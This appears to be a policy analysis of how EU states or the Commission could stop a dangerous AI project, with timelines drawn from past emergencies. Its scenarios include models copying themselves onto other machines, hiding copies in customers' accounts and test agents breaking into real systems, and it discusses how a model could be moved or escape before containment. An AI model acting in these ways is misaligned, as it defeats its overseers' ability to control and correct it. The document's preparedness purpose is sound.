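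The signs are also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who had seen it remained very uncertain about it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that testing the models from outside is also becoming less reliable.

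A numerical threshold only partly solves this problem. Anthropic's safety policy sets one that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. A government whose powers depended on this threshold would have to settle that disagreement before it could act.

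Forethought proposes that companies continually measure their software progress and share the results with trusted outsiders, which would at least give officials the same figures as the company. Narayanan suggests a different trigger, AI research that runs without human involvement, which he considers a better target for regulation than computing power or harm. An inspector could check whether people still approved the main steps of a project before anyone was hurt.

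Officials could also respond to an uncertain warning by drafting an order without issuing it. If the Commission had drafted its gas regulation at the first sign of trouble in 2022 and kept it ready, a false alarm would have wasted little more than the lawyers' time.

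## Who would move first to stop an AI project in Europe

If a dangerous AI project were running in a European data centre, the host country's government would probably give the first order to stop it. If the model ran in the United States, the US government would probably act before any European authority. Both predictions assume that the government hears of the danger early and wants to act, and either assumption could be wrong.

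### Where Europe's AI computers are

Europe has about 5% of the world's computing power for training advanced AI, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about AI and Europe's future. The forecast puts the capacity of Europe's AI data centres at about 2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power by the end of 2026. Two American sites together have roughly the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1.04 GW and Colossus 2 in Tennessee about 0.95 GW.

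Most of the European capacity is in the Nordic countries. Some of that is in Norway, which is outside the EU, so no EU government could send police there. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners Nscale and Aker announced a Norwegian site near Narvik with an initial 230 megawatts and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, as ITPro reported.

The EU's best-known developer, Mistral, is much smaller than its American rivals. In March 2026 it borrowed €722 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data centre (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*). If each chip and its share of the server draw about 2 kilowatts, the total would be less than 30 megawatts, under 3% of New Carlisle's capacity. Mistral wants up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity across Europe by 2030, but almost none of it existed in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells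 1GW of compute it has not built yet*).

A training run as large as those of the leading American developers is therefore unlikely to be under way in the EU in late 2026. A smaller run could still be dangerous, for example if a company found a much more efficient method or continued training a powerful model that someone else had released.

Companies other than the owner often depend on a data centre. American cloud companies control nearly 70% of the European cloud market, according to Yu (2026), who heads the research organisation Centre for Net Zero. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reported that Microsoft has agreed to use part of the capacity that Mistral is building. A minister who closed a Mistral data centre might therefore interrupt service to Microsoft's customers too.

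France is likely to become Europe's most important host of AI computing capacity. Europe 2031 forecasts that it will have 37% of European capacity by 2031, followed by Norway and Germany with 9% each. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) found that the ten largest projects make up more than half of the planned total, and lists a SoftBank data centre and a Mistral campus in France among the large projects. The Commission has proposed five "gigafactories" for training advanced models, each with the equivalent of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the think tank interface. If the EU funds such a site, the Commission could include a right to halt work in the contract.

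Europe 2031 warns that some announced projects may never be built, and that no complete public list of European AI data centres exists. A government should know of the large sites on its territory, because they need building permits and grid connections, but it may not know what tenants are running there.

### Why the host state might move first

Three advantages suggest that the host state would move first. It controls the police and can regulate the power supply, one of its ministers can sign an order within hours, and the Commission has to rely on the company or on national officers to carry out its orders.

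Large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators that can keep them running for a day or more after the power is cut, so officers would probably have to enter the building to stop a project quickly. They would need someone who could end the training job and lock up the saved copies of the model. Few police forces are likely to have such people, and the company's own engineers might not help.

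A minister can sign an order within hours only if a suitable law exists. Italy's health minister had such a law in February 2020 and closed ten towns the day after the first test result. The French government had to rely on a judge-made doctrine to act against TikTok, and the Dutch government had to use a 1952 law against Nexperia. Lawyers in either country might have to improvise in a similar way to stop an AI training run.

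The Commission's lack of police matters only if the company refuses to obey. Anthropic switched off two models on the evening it received the US directive, without police coming to enforce it. A developer that sells to customers across the EU would also have strong reasons to comply with the Commission.

Who would issue the first order therefore depends less on physical control than on who knows about the danger and who is willing to accept the political consequences of acting. Physical control matters more in determining who could enforce an order against an unwilling company.

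### A domestic company training in one country

Suppose that a French company is training a model in its own data centre in France. Its engineers find that an early version has begun copying itself onto other machines in the building. The government might need the following times, estimated from past emergencies:

| Stage | Estimated time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Same day to more than 3 months | OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission of the July incidents before the public knew; the RubyGems incident of May became public in September |
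| Legal basis | A few hours to 7 days | Spain already had a power to declare a state of alarm; Dutch officials took 7 days from the first reports on Nexperia to a decision in principle |
| Decision | A few hours to 5 days | Spain's cabinet acted overnight; the Dutch minister took 5 days to consult colleagues and sign |
| Execution | A few hours to 2 days | Most Spanish controllers were back within hours of the order; a court suspended Nexperia's chief executive 2 days after the order |

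Once the government knew about the run, stopping it would take about one day if events went as they did in Spain, or two weeks if they went as they did at Nexperia's headquarters. The Commission could perhaps sign an order as quickly, but only if the AI Act covered the project, which is doubtful for a company that has never released a model.

The upper end of the range assumes that the government wants to stop the company, but the government may have invested in it. Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution, is one of five large customers that have committed to buy Mistral's future computing capacity. The commitments last about five years and allow no early exit, according to Stanciuc. If ministers halted a Mistral project, they would damage a supplier the state had chosen to depend on.

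*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that simulated a crisis of this kind in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the developer, the cabinet had to admit a failure of governance and accept the consequences of moving against a strategic asset. It also had no reliable way to test the model, so it relied on the developer's own account of the risks.

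An exercise probably understates this reluctance, because its participants don't risk losing an election or an investment. Germany's financial regulator sided with Wirecard against its critics for more than a year. But close ties to a company can also help a government act sooner. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to get information from developers. A chief executive who depends on the state might also agree to pause a run after a single phone call. State backing may therefore help a government detect a problem sooner but make it slower to decide what to do, especially if the evidence is unclear.

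The AI Office might also know of an incident before the host government does. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities only "as appropriate". The AI Office could warn the government within an hour if it knew whom to call. But it might first spend days deciding whether the report was serious, and in that time it could prepare its own order.

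If the company had never sold a model, it might not have to report to either of them. The government would then depend on an employee to warn it. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that even staff at AI companies feel powerless to control the pace of change. Some of them might well contact a regulator if they had a safe way to.

### An American model sold in the EU

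Suppose a model runs on servers in the United States and has customers across Europe, and its developer discovers that it has been hiding copies of itself in customers' accounts. The US government could directly reach the company's managers, engineers and computers. It used this advantage in June 2026, in what Fortune (2026) called the government's most significant intervention to date in an AI company's operations.

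| Stage | US government | Commission | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Same day | Same day to 15 days, or months if the company does not report | The Fable 5 bypass was public; the EU code allows 2 to 15 days for a first report |
| Legal basis | Up to 2 days, including the decision | A few hours to 3 days | US export controls; the Commission reused its 2020 export power for vaccines |
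| Decision | See above | 1 to 8 days | The Commission endorsed the Banco Popular sale overnight and took 8 days over vaccines |
| Execution | Up to 7 hours | A few hours to 7 days | Anthropic's shutdown in June; Meta had 5 working days to restore access to WhatsApp |

Seven hours passed between the directive's arrival and 12.25am the next day, when *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown. The Commission would need one to 18 days to act after learning of the problem. The one-day figure is optimistic because the Commission's interim power is untested.

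A national regulator might act before the Commission. Italy's data protection authority took two days to issue an order against DeepSeek. But in a crisis, the authority could act only if the company had broken data protection law, and its order would cover only Italy.

A US order would not necessarily protect Europeans. The June directive barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models and, as the company noted, did not affect its other models. Another order might cut European customers off from a dangerous model while American engineers kept using it. If the model then escaped, losing access would not have made Europeans any safer. AI World described the June directive as a sign of how dependent Europe had become on the United States, though it also suggested that export controls may have been used because they were the legal tool available.

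European governments would also have little influence over when the model came back. The Commerce Department dropped its controls in June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Those commitments might satisfy American officials without addressing a European concern, such as how the model behaves in a hospital's network.

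The US government might also decide not to act. President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", and his administration opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the government saw the model as an advantage over China, it might tolerate a danger that worried EU officials. The first order to stop the project would then have to come from Europe.

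A European order would have less effect than an American one. A developer could respond to an order from the Commission by blocking European internet addresses and leaving the model running everywhere else. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports a related complaint from sceptical members of the European Parliament, who pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

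Losing the European market could still persuade a company to fix a problem it would otherwise have ignored. But this pressure works slowly, because a company can manage without European sales for a few weeks, and there might be no more time than that to act.

To order even a simple withdrawal, the Commission would need to know exactly what it was withdrawing. Cornelißen reported that in September the Commission's spokesman would not comment on which versions of the models involved in the recent incidents were available in the EU. An order that named one version might miss another with the same fault.

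### A project spread over several countries

The hardest case for a host state is a project spread across several countries. Suppose a company with its head office in Paris trains a model on linked data centres in France, Portugal and Sweden, and serves customers with copies of an earlier version running in Germany. France would probably move first, because the managers are there. But the project would stop completely only once all four countries had acted, or the company itself had shut down every site.

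| Stage | First country | Last country | Precedent for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Same day to more than 3 months | A few hours to 12 days later | Dublin heard of the Northern Ireland clause the same day; the public heard of the Nexperia order after 12 |
| Legal basis | A few hours to 7 days | About the same, under a different law | France and Germany used different laws to keep masks at home |
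| Decision | A few hours to 5 days | A few hours to several weeks, or never | European countries grounded the 737 MAX within hours of each other; only Italy blocked ChatGPT |
| Execution | A few hours to 2 days | The same, or never if local managers refuse | Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary did not obey the Dutch order |

If each of the four governments had an 80% chance of stopping its part of the project within three days, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would do so would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 6%. Governments influence each other, so the real chance would be higher, but one slow government could still allow the project to continue.

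The French government could avoid this problem by ordering the head office to shut down all the sites, which would work if managers abroad complied. A Commission order would be stronger, because it would bind the company throughout the EU and oblige the other governments to help enforce it. If the AI Act covered the project, the Commission would have its best chance in this case of stopping the whole project before the national governments did.

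Closing one site would still help. In most large training runs the chips constantly exchange results, so the run would stall if the French site shut down. Engineers could restart it from a saved copy on the remaining computers after reorganising the work, which might take hours or days. The other governments could use that time to act. The copies in Germany that serve customers would not be affected.

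The company could also move the work before police arrived. A trained model might fill 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in 27 minutes, and a few servers may be enough to run it elsewhere. Continuing a large training run would require thousands of free chips, which are so scarce that Mistral can sell capacity years before building it. An order that leaked might therefore still stop a training run, but not a model that is already running.

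Stanciuc reported that Mistral already lets customers choose whether their requests are processed in Europe or the United States. A provider that can route requests abroad could keep serving German customers after Germany had closed the local servers.

### Proposals for acting faster

Detection could take anywhere from the same day to several months, the widest range of any stage in all three cases. Signing faster would save a few days at most, yet many published proposals focus on what officials should do after detection.

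*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND Europe, sets out the most complete plan for a loss of control over AI. It found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that governments track computing resources and protect employees who report dangers, and that developers set up escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Tracking and protected reporting would help detect incidents sooner, and rehearsed procedures would speed up the decision.

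Other countries have considered similar preparations. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposed that the US government borrow methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, which also deal with threats whose form and timing are unknown. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that they could stop a project quickly.

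Officials may trust a plan too much. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Officials following a plan that assumed the model was still in one building could then waste the first day.

Agreed triggers would mainly shorten the time officials take to decide. In the RAND exercises, officials without clear triggers spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a possible scale of five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed signs of a loss of control. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use.

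The incidents of summer 2026 show that such a scale is hard to apply. The agents were taking part in tests, which suggests level 1, but they broke into real organisations' systems, which suggests level 2 or higher. Officials could lose a day arguing about the level, much as lawyers argue about whether the AI Act covers testing.

Triggers also produce false alarms, which could easily outnumber real emergencies. Suppose officials receive 1,000 reports a year, and only one is a real emergency. If their test flags the real one and 1% of the others, they would get about ten false alarms for each real one. If every alarm led to a two-week halt, companies and voters would soon demand an end to the system. It would be wiser to let the trigger start an inspection or a pause of a few hours, and to require more evidence for a longer halt.

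Governments could also draft orders in advance, which would shorten the search for a legal basis and part of the decision. In the French case, this might save several days if the lawyers would otherwise follow the Dutch timetable, but very little if they already had a suitable law. Drafts could become outdated as companies change their sites and suppliers, and a minister with an order ready might be tempted to use it against a company that was merely inconvenient. Requiring the government to publish its reasons within a few days would make such misuse harder.

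More staff at the AI Office would help it detect problems, because officials could test models themselves and read reports sooner. Shamir and colleagues list independent technical capacity among the priorities from their exercises. But recruiting them would take many months, and the office might hire away the few experts that national governments rely on.

More staff would not solve every problem. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, has said the Commission's working methods do not suit such fast-changing developments. If a report has to pass through several layers of management, adding a hundred analysts below them would not get it to a commissioner any sooner.

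The largest legal change would be a standing EU power to halt any dangerous AI project, including one that had never put a model on the market. It would cut the search for a legal basis from days or weeks to hours, and would settle whether the EU can act against models still in testing. The EU would have to pass an ordinary law to create this power, which would probably take too long for an emergency in 2027.

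It would also be the easiest of these powers to abuse. Governments could press the Commission to use it against a competitor of their own companies, or foreign governments could suspect the Commission of having done so. The American precedent is not reassuring, since Anthropic called the June order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*) and the Commerce Department never publicly explained it.

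A mistaken halt could make people less safe. About 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Anthropic's Mythos models through a cybersecurity programme in June, according to Fortune. If an authority shut down such a model, the firms would lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers could keep using the models they had.

### Whether coordination matters more than speed

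Some officials and researchers would prioritize a common European position. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that awareness of advanced AI was uneven across European governments and that Europe had limited leverage over the AI industry. It proposed that a prominent figure prepare a European strategy, ideally within six months, and present it to the European Council. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies. Uuk reports that the EU has also backed a plan by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

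Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, so a single member state can stop only a very small share of the world's total. No European government can halt a training run in the United States, but a united EU might persuade the US government to halt one, or at least get a warning sooner.

Even with faster procedures, the country hosting a project could have a financial reason to delay stopping it. Suppose that halting the project costs the host €5 billion and prevents expected damage of €27 billion, spread evenly over the 27 member states. The EU as a whole would gain €22 billion, but the host would pay €5 billion to avoid €1 billion of damage to itself. If the member states had agreed beforehand to share the cost equally, each would pay about €0.2 billion and all would benefit. Such an agreement would make the host act sooner.

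Those who put speed first can answer that an emergency may not leave time to reach agreements. In the RAND exercises, international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. A government can lift a mistaken halt after a few days, but it cannot recall a model that has spread to thousands of computers. A quick national order can also lead to a coordinated response, as the groundings of the 737 MAX did within an afternoon.

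If other countries would like to host the project, the first country's order to stop it would give the company notice to leave. Supporters of coordination can therefore argue that a fast order by one country may be worse than a slightly later order by several. Supporters of speed can reply that the company might move or copy the model during the delay anyway, particularly if it already suspected that governments were discussing an order.

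The two sides disagree less about preparation. The priorities that Shamir and colleagues drew from their exercises include agreed thresholds and international frameworks that can start quickly. Governments could negotiate cost-sharing, triggers and a list of contacts now, leaving only the order to stop a project for the emergency.

Coordinating with other governments makes it harder to keep a planned order secret. The Dutch minister told few people about the Nexperia order for fear of a leak. If each government had a 3% chance of leaking a planned order, independently of the others, the chance of a leak would be 56% if all 27 were told and about 11% if only four were. This is a reason to tell the countries that host the computers, and the Commission if its powers apply, before the order is issued, and the other governments once the police are inside.
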